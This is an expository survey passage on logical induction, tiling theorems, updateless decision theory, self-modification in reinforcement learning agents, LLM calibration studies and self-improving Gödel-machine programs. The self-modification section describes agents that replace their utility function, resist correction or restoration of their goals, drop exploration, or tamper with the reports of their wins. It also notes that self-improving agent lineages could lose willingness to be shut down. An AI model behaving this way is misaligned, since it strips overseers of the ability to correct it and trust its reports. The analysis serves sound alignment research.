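Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. We could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. This is a serious weakness for an agent that has to decide now whether to let its successor take over, because the agent can't tell whether its self-trust is justified yet.

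The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check a set of prices, it considers every way of making the firm's sentences true or false, which for 100 sentences means more than 10³⁰ combinations. It may have to check many sets before it finds a suitable one. It also can't direct its computation toward a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues intended it as a theoretical ideal and hoped that practical methods might borrow from it.

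Some limitations of logical induction would remain on a faster computer. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalization as it sees more instances. For example, a logical inductor may never become certain that a program runs forever, although it learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable number of steps.

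Other systems that assign probabilities to sentences face a similar conflict. We saw that arithmetic can't define the probabilities in Gaifman and Snir's framework. In 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* found that the most natural way to weaken such systems makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. Logical induction avoids this conflict by making only each day's prices computable, but those prices can be incoherent.

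### Bayesian logical induction

Some later work tries to describe thinking in Bayesian terms again. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* starts from Sam Eisenstat's proposed prior over logical sentences and looks for a version based on programs that can print endless lists of sentences. Demski and colleagues describe a different idea of Eisenstat's, Bayesian logical induction, in which the reasoner treats its own next set of prices as an observation.

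Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor whose prices already respect "and", "or" and "not" every day. On any given day, the market deals only in a limited set of sentences, which Demski and colleagues call small. We can set the prices of the remaining, large sentences however we like without helping any efficient trader. A sentence that states the whole price list for a later day is large. Eisenstat uses this freedom to impose three conditions:

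1. Small sentences keep their original prices, apart from rounding, which leaves only finitely many possible price lists for each day.
2. On the supposition that a later day's price list will be Q, the present credence in any sentence is its price in Q.
3. The present price of a sentence is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the present probabilities of those lists.

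Suppose the price of A is 0.6 today and will be either 0.9 or 0.4 tomorrow. The third condition then requires a probability of 0.4 for the list with A at 0.9 and 0.6 for the list with A at 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. If tomorrow's list has A at 0.9, the reasoner conditionalizes on that list and its credence in A becomes 0.9. Every change in credence is now conditionalization, even if it comes from reasoning alone.

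The second condition is an exact form of Reflection, so it conflicts with arithmetic on sentences such as G₁. The construction allows this conflict because it requires large sentences to obey only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner need not yet have worked out what a whole price list implies about G₁.

Demski and colleagues find a more basic gap, which is that a reasoner can meet all three conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. If the prices then change, it has to conditionalize on something it gave probability zero. Its probabilities for small sentences would probably imply some change, so its beliefs about individual prices would conflict with its beliefs about whole lists. They conclude that large sentences need further conditions. Martín Soto has proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general statement should carry over to each of its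 instances, even when the instance is a large sentence.

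## When an expected-utility maximiser leaves itself unmodified

An agent can have coherent credences, learn by conditionalizing and satisfy Reflection, and still have a reason to rewrite itself. The reason may be a flaw in how it turns its credences into choices.

### What it means for a property to tile

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones, meaning that the earlier versions do not prefer to modify the later ones in ways that could remove those properties. The name comes from tile patterns, which repeat across a floor. Demski and colleagues make this definition exact by treating each version as an agent-moment, the agent as it makes a single decision.

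A desirable property seldom tiles by itself. If an agent's reason for keeping a safety rule depends on how it makes decisions, the agent must also keep that way of making decisions. Theorems about tiling are therefore usually about whole agent designs.

The two agent-moments can also belong to different agents. An AI that trusts its human overseers in this sense does not want to interfere when they decide to change it or shut it down. AI researchers call this property corrigibility.

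### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, shows why an agent might want to bind its later self. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules before the toss.

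| Policy | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent has seen heads, it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying would cost $10 and gain nothing, so an agent that chooses by its updated credences refuses. Omega foresees this and gives the agent nothing if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can foresee this too and should be willing to spend up to $45 on a modification that would make it pay, so choosing by updated credences doesn't tile.

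This is consistent with Brown's proof that no updating rule has a higher expected utility than conditionalization, because the proof adds up an act's utility only over the worlds where the agent receives the evidence it is responding to. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to heads also affects what it gets in worlds where the coin lands tails.

### Updateless decision theory

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular decision theories, both choose actions using the agent's updated credences. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had taken them. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 as an alternative. Roughly, a UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would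 be in.

Let π be the agent's policy, a table that gives an action for every possible observation. The statement π(o) = a then means "on observing o, I do a". Let u be utility and let E be the expected value according to the agent's prior, before it has observed anything. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, is

π(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a).

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that keeps using its prior still assigns tails a probability of 0.5 after seeing heads. Paying on heads therefore has an expected value of $45 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays without needing to commit itself in advance.

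UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the prior gives probability q to the agent pressing green on the other try, the expected payoff is 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red. The agent therefore presses red if q is below 1/3, although pressing green twice would pay more.

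Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once:

π = the policy σ with the highest E(u | π = σ).

It compares $10 for two green presses, $5 for two red ones and nothing for a mixture, so it always presses green.

### Two simple tiling theorems

No design can tile if the environment rewards agents for abandoning it. Demski and colleagues therefore assume the environment is fair, meaning it responds to what agents do but not to how they think. A fair environment may punish agents for walking east, for example, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

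To make this precise, they pair each self-modifying action with an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. A robot might hold a soldering iron to its circuits, or only pretend to. We can remove the self-modifications from a policy by replacing each one with its imitation and writing the responses it would have forced directly into the table. The result, after as many repetitions as necessary, is the effective policy. The first assumption is:

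- **Policy Fairness.** If σ₁ and σ₂ have the same effective policy, then E(u | π = σ₁) = E(u | π = σ₂).

Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, because the effective version of that policy is worth exactly as much. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation and so has no later decision-maker to trust. In practice, a powerful agent would have to do new calculations in each situation, and under the Vingean principle it must trust decisions it can't predict.

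UDT 1.0 fits this principle better because it chooses one action at a time, but it needs a safeguard against coordination failures. Let τ be the table of actions the agent will actually take.

- **Policy Coordination.** If E(u | π = σ) ≥ E(u | π = τ), then E(u | π(o) = σ(o)) ≥ E(u | π(o) = τ(o)) for every observation o.

If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good as the agent's own action. The agent that presses red twice violates this condition because pressing green twice is a better policy, but a single green press looks worse. On its first try, that agent would welcome a modification that forced it to press green on its second.

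The second theorem states that, under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did at some observation, Policy Fairness would imply that its effective policy is worth as much as its actual one. Policy Coordination would then imply that imitating the modification looks at least as good as making it, a contradiction. Demski and colleagues object that this theorem, too, explains little about trust, because it simply assumes that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

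### The third theorem

In the third theorem, the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. Suppose that at observation o it is considering a self-modifying action m, which would force its response to another observation, o′, to be b. Let m̂ be the imitation of m. Below, a stands for any action at o that does not modify the agent, and a′ for any action at o′. We also need two descriptions of an action at o′:

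- J is the action at o′ in the best pair, meaning the a′ for which the maximum over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = a′) is highest.
- K is the best action at o′ considered separately, meaning the a′ with the highest E(u | π(o′) = a′).

The agent can understand both descriptions without having worked out which actions they pick out. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one observation. It can't change the response it is itself part of, and the response it forces can't be another self-modification.
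- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying oneself to do b is worth the same as imitating the modification and doing b anyway: E(u | π(o) = m) = E(u | π(o) = m̂ and π(o′) = b).
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent values "whichever action is in the best pair" at least as highly as the best pair it can name: max over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = J) ≥ max over a′ and a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = a′).
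- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best action considered separately is also the one in the best pair: P(K = J) = 1.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0: P(π(o′) = K) = 1.

The proof starts with the value of the modification and shows that something else is always worth at least as much:

1. E(u | π(o) = m) = E(u | π(o) = m̂ and π(o′) = b), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
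2. This is ≤ max over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = b), because m̂ is one of the actions that a can be.
3. This is ≤ max over a′ and a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = a′), because b is one of the actions that a′ can be.
4. This is ≤ max over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This is = max over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = K), by Action Coordination.
6. This is = max over a of E(u | π(o) = a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do K, so supposing it adds nothing.

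The last line is the value of the best action that leaves the agent unmodified, so m can't be strictly better. Steps 5 and 6 also require the agent to give each such action a positive probability, because an agent that is certain of something may not stay certain of it when it supposes an event with probability zero.

Steps 1 to 3 concern particular actions. From step 4 onward, the agent reasons about an action it knows only by description, and the description mentions the agent's own expected values, so one expectation appears inside another. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this with Christiano's 2013 probability function, but add that it isn't computationally feasible.

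### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues consider one assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A strong player might reasonably expect to find a good move, but the assumption requires the agent's estimate to be at least as high as if it had already found the best one. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

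An agent with ordinary coherent probabilities can prefer to modify itself merely because it is unsure that it will later choose the best option. Suppose that, after its best unmodifying action, the agent values a later choice of b at $8 and a later choice of c at $6, and is 70% confident that it will choose b. Leaving itself alone is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = $7.40, while forcing itself to choose b is worth $8, so it prefers the modification. Assumptions that rule this out must make the average equal to its highest term, which is possible only if all the probability is on the highest-valued options. The agent must therefore be certain that it will choose an action it already values most, and if there is only one such action, it already knows which action it will choose.

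The chess comparison also shows a problem with Fine-Grained Fairness. The assumption gives the same value to supposing that you will sacrifice your queen next move and to binding yourself now to sacrifice it. An agent that will think further before acting should value these differently, because only the first lets it infer that it will have found a good reason for the sacrifice.

An agent with a reflective oracle could look ahead to the results of its own calculations, so it would not have to estimate an unknown choice. But *Seeking collaborators* notes that a theorem that relied on this would not satisfy the Vingean principle.

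### Self-modification in reinforcement learning

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines a different source of harmful self-modification, the way an agent evaluates its future. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation. With each action, the agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent gives later utility less weight than earlier utility.

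In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it runs the command depends on which of three methods it uses to evaluate the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to self-modification |
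| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its current or its future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent types the command. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the most utility it can get is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and typing the command gets it all 10. From then on it doesn't care about chess, though it may want to prevent anyone from restoring its old utility function. The ignorant agent has no reason to type the command or avoid it, because it assumes it will go on playing as before. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, and counts this as a loss by its current standards.

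Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. At each step, an optimal agent wouldn't adopt a policy that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, adopting that policy would have a lower expected value than keeping the initial one. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

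To preserve its goals, an agent must foresee what a modification would do and judge the results by its present utility function. Gandhi does both when he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill and his present values oppose killing. Designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which is convenient because some changes are useful, such as making the agent faster without changing its behavior.

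The realistic agent updates its beliefs in the usual way, but it doesn't want to bind itself as in counterfactual mugging, because observations in this model depend only on what has actually happened. Omega's payment depends on what the agent *would* have done if the coin had landed differently. The theorem also allows an agent to adopt a policy under which it would behave badly in situations it will never reach. This is harmless in this model but could be harmful if Omega responds to what the agent would do in those situations.

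A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, so it resists correction even if that function is wrong. If its designers intended the function to change as the agent learned more about human values, the agent has an incentive to stop the learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem doesn't prevent the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports its wins, because that changes its observations, not its utility function.

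### Work since the 2025 theorems

Both models assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. Demski dropped this assumption in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's later calculations. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) responds to some philosophers' objection that UDT doesn't really disagree with the older theories, because UDT is about which policy is best to have and the older theories are about which action is best now. Demski argues that a decision problem should specify how any given decision procedure would come to face it, so that we can compare how well different procedures do on average. By this standard, agents that pay in counterfactual mugging do better.

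The comparison is fair only if the problem gives the agent accurate probabilities. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. But if everyone in the problem followed it, everyone would smoke, and smoking would stop being a sign of cancer. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory can't consistently believe that the statistics apply to it.

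Demski considers two definitions of accuracy. Under the first, the agent's credences after an observation must match the true probabilities given that observation. UDT is then optimal. Under the second, Omega may not deceive the agents it imagines, so an agent that seems to see heads must allow for the possibility that it exists only in Omega's imagination. In counterfactual mugging, it would consider this 50% likely, so paying would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 even by its updated credences, and it wouldn't need UDT to justify paying. Demski thinks the first definition is more general but is open to the two being equivalent.

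*Coherent Care* also allows for an agent that refuses to pay. Such an agent might care only about what happens in the real world, and treat the coin toss as determining which world is real. Demski hasn't fully worked out this idea.

More recent work returns to agents that choose by updated credences. In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski describes a project with Anson Berns that adapts Dorst and colleagues' conditions for deference to logical inductors. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, the other progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. They use AI models to write the proofs and the proof checker Lean to verify them. Demski has several times found large gaps between the models' English claims and what Lean had verified, and is rewriting the results by hand. The project leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling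 prophecies.

### Replacing perfect knowledge with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the third theorem's assumptions. The manuscript is unsigned and undated, and is on the personal website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, since the site lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" as Ed's own and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

The manuscript first allows the agent to undervalue its unknown later choice by some amount ε. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so the agent may then prefer a modification by at most ε. In the example with b and c, ε is $0.60. Errors in the agent's knowledge of its decision rule and in its coordination add to this bound in the same way.

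According to the manuscript, if an agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error over all rounds shrinks to zero, provided that one of several further conditions holds. One is that the agent's choice at o is not evidence about its choice at o′. Without this condition, the agent can prefer the worse action. For example, suppose action x yields 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the choice at o′, and action y yields 0.8 or 0.1. Action x is better either way, but if doing x is a sign of the worse choice at o′ and doing y is a sign of the better one, the agent values x at 0.2 and y at 0.8. An alternative condition is that the agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

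An average that shrinks to zero gives limited protection against permanent changes. An agent could strongly prefer a modification in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the average would still approach zero. Only seven such rounds occur by round 1,000,000, but the agent needs only one to make an irreversible modification. The manuscript also still considers only modifications that change a single response, and it assumes that the successor uses the same set of probabilities as its predecessor.

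### Permanent changes and mistaken priors

Many of the most important modifications would change more than one response. An agent that replaced its learning rule could alter infinitely many later choices, either directly or through a chain of further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, but not completely for agents that learn. An agent can try a different response once and see what happens, but it can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

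The theorems also use the agent's own prior to evaluate every modification. The agent that has the infection test backwards could satisfy all their assumptions, and would then not want to correct itself. The problem is more serious for UDT, because a UDT agent keeps using its original prior to make every choice. If it took a logical inductor's early, nearly arbitrary credences as that prior, it would go on acting on them.

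Demski and colleagues hope to limit the damage, because a UDT agent often acts as if it had updated. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent first sees some practice tosses of the coin, whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. If it sees 20 heads in a row, the probability of heads on the real toss rises to 21/22.

In one variant, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. If h is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worth 100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h, which is positive only when h is below 10/11. After 20 heads, h is above that, so the agent refuses, as if it had updated on the practice tosses. In another variant, Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving up the $10. Paying after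 20 heads then also raises the agent's chance of a reward in worlds where the practice tosses went differently, so the agent pays. In both variants, the agent acts as if it updates on the practice tosses exactly when Omega does.

An agent that treated the results of its own thinking in the same way could overrule a bad prior once it had thought longer, unless it had a specific reason not to. Nobody has shown how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by calculating. In *Seeking collaborators*, Demski also hopes to build on "open-minded updatelessness", in which an agent tries to act on a prior it doesn't yet know.

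## Language models and self-improving programs

The tiling theorems describe idealized agents. Researchers have studied how far existing AI systems have the properties these theorems assume, mostly in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Three numbers that might be a credence

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose we want a model's credence in rain tomorrow. We could look at any of these:

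- **Stated probability.** We ask for a percentage, and the model writes "70%".
- **Token probability.** We ask for a yes or no, and read off the probability the model gives to the token "yes".
- **Acted-on probability.** We offer the model bets and work out which credence would explain its choices.

These numbers can differ because the model's basic task is to predict text, not weather. If it gives the token "70" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4, those are probabilities of its possible answers, not of rain. The percentage it writes is also text, and may reflect how people usually express confidence. Neither number has to affect the model's choices. On Ramsey's view of belief as a disposition to act, only the probability the model acts on is a credence, but it is the hardest to measure because choices also depend on what the agent wants.

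*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) considers both stated and token probabilities unreliable. It uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to read what each model wrote and estimate how confident the text sounds.

### Predictable changes of mind

If an agent satisfies the averaged form of Reflection, it can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction. He et al. looked for such predictable movements in six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. In each set-up, a model answered more than 100 questions of one kind. Some asked for forecasts of real events, some came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and some asked whether a conference should accept a paper.

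The score M is the slope of the line that best fits

change in credence = a + M × starting credence.

If M is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model strengthens its initial opinion. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions, and significantly so in 48. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. When M is 0.103, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.04 more in a single step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.5.

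Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when the models were told to favor their initial view. Having a model debate a copy of itself helped with forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but not with papers, where 11 of 18 were significantly positive.

Reflection restricts the changes an agent *expects*, not those that occur, so a positive score doesn't prove that a model violates it. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.4 to another 100, of which 20 are true. If careful reasoning moves these credences to 0.8 and 0.2, M is positive, but the model has only corrected overcautious first guesses that it may have had no reason to distrust. If such corrections explained the scores, higher scores should go with better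 accuracy. He and colleagues found the opposite for forecasts, where set-ups with larger scores had larger squared errors, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. Hardening therefore seems the better explanation for the forecasts. They found no such link for papers, and the Reddit questions have no known answers against which to check accuracy.

Measuring confidence through a second model can distort the score in either direction. If GPT-4o overestimates the starting credence by chance, its next estimate will probably be lower, so random errors push M below zero and can't explain the positive results. A change of tone could explain them, because a model that writes more assertively as its argument proceeds will seem to have become more confident, even if it would accept the same bets as before. Other models and two human raters mostly agreed with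 GPT-4o, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.88, but they were judging the same text and could have made the same mistake.

The score also misses some failures. A model that added 0.1 to every credence would have a slope of zero, although all its changes would be predictable. A model with the party planner's random-number bug, which leaves the average credence unchanged, would also have a slope of zero.

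The models in this study received no new evidence while they reasoned. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had earlier tested how models learn from examples in a prompt. Although He and colleagues cite it as refuting the hypothesis that this kind of learning is Bayesian, they also cite a 2025 result that models can update correctly after seeing enough coin tosses.

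### Forecasts that don't fit together

A model's probabilities can conflict with one another even at a single time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for probabilities on sets of logically related questions, asking each question separately. They ran ten checks with 500 sets of questions each, but used only 50 sets per check for o1-preview because it was expensive. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended.

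Paleka and colleagues measure the incoherence of a set of forecasts by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by trading against them. A set fails if this profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit available when a forecaster gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

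OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, often failed:

| Requirement | Failures on market questions | Failures on news questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

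The last requirement is the law of total probability, from which we derived the averaged form of Reflection for agents that conditionalize. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, but its probabilities for each possible forecast tonight, and for rain given each forecast, imply an average of 0.5. If it conditionalizes perfectly on the forecast, its probability for rain will fall by 0.1 on average, which it could have calculated beforehand.

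The failures with reworded questions suggest that many of the other failures aren't mistakes in logic. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so two of its answers may conflict simply because they came from separate runs. The conflicts are also between probabilities the model states, and it might act on steadier ones. Even then, a user who traded at the stated probabilities could still lose money because of the conflicts.

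Models with more coherent forecasts were usually more accurate. The correlation between overall incoherence and squared error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more coherent by asking it related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove the profit a bookmaker could make from their inconsistencies. This reduced failures on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. They point out that a forecaster that always answered 50% would pass several of the checks.

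### Predicting its own success

A model deciding whether to start a task needs to estimate the probability that it will succeed. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported early success in training models to predict which questions they could answer, although the models' probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for its probability of solving a task before testing whether it could. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its probability. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they did solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than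 older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Next, Barkan and colleagues offered the models contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts and could see its earlier results. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract offered. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them and making a profit. Yet all the models continued to predict success more than half the time.

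Barkan and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their choices about whether to accept contracts. Each model almost always accepted a contract when its stated probability was above some threshold and declined when it was below. They infer that the models are risk-averse and maximize expected utility given their stated probabilities. For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 treats losing $1 as about 2.3 times as bad as gaining $1 is good, since 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3.

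But the same choices could come from a risk-neutral agent that acts on different probabilities from the ones it states. If it acts on a credence of 0.5 whenever it states 0.7, it will also have a threshold of 0.7. Sonnet 3.5 fits this description as well as it fits risk aversion, because it became much more selective while its stated confidence fell only a little. The experiment shows a stable relation between the probabilities the models state and the ones they act on, but it doesn't show that they are equal. The models also gave their percentage and then their decision in the same reply, so some may have been matching the decision to the number they had just written.

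In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and stated their probability of success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others. A steady rise in average confidence is a predictable change in stated probability, which a slope like M could miss.

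Models also have trouble predicting other features of their behavior. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict, for example, whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones weren't consistently better. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior failed to predict some properties of longer responses. The paper suggests that the models may predict themselves by a kind of internal simulation, which is too limited to cover a long response. If so, they have the same difficulty as an agent that tries to decide whether to trust its successor by working out everything the successor will do.

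The newest models in these studies, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Accepting a change by proof or by test

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the grading, however, and none of the work was fully autonomous. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI's help was a large part of the reason.

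In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would make such changes to itself only with a proof. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and utility function, and it rewrites its code as soon as it proves that a rewrite would be useful. The proof must also show that it wouldn't be better to keep looking for another rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal. But the machine can make only the improvements it can prove useful from its axioms. If the new version would also act on proofs, the machine may face the Löbian obstacle when it tries to justify trusting that version in general.

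Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, because nobody can prove that most changes to a real AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the language model inside. Their program started with one simple agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and edit files. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

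1. Choose an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the agent study records of its own attempts at coding tasks, propose an improvement and write it into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent didn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have excluded them.

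| Benchmark used during the run | Benchmark used for the final test | Starting agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages) | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains also carried over to other language models. When both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The program left the language models unchanged and rewrote only the surrounding code, which determines how an agent uses its tools and organizes its work.

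If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the best of many such scores is probably partly due to luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Anyone who took 38% as their estimate of the best agent's success rate could have predicted that a fuller test would lower that estimate.

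In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit this risk by capping the total chance that the program ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. If the cap is 5%, the program could allow a 2.5% risk on its first test, 1.25% on its second, and so on. By the tenth test, the allowed risk is about 0.005%, so the program must gather much more evidence for each change or reject more real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the objective that the tests measure.

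### The assumption behind the tests

Zhang and colleagues say that their approach depends on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are also better at improving themselves. They have some evidence for it. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. But the tests only measure how well an agent solves coding problems, not how well it judges which changes to make to itself, especially in situations unlike the benchmark. That matters less in this program than it might, because the agents can't edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

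*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that removes part of this protection. In the original program, each agent looked for improvements by following a fixed procedure written by people. The new version lets agents rewrite that procedure too, so they no longer depend on coding skill being the same as skill at self-improvement. But a bad change can then affect how the agents judge later changes.

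The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a program with the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real program has to estimate the value from the descendants produced so far, which are weak evidence about later generations that will face new choices. The scores also still come from a benchmark, so a line of agents could score well while losing a property the benchmark doesn't measure, such as willingness to be shut down. A property that tiles would not be lost this way, but a high score doesn't show that any property tiles.

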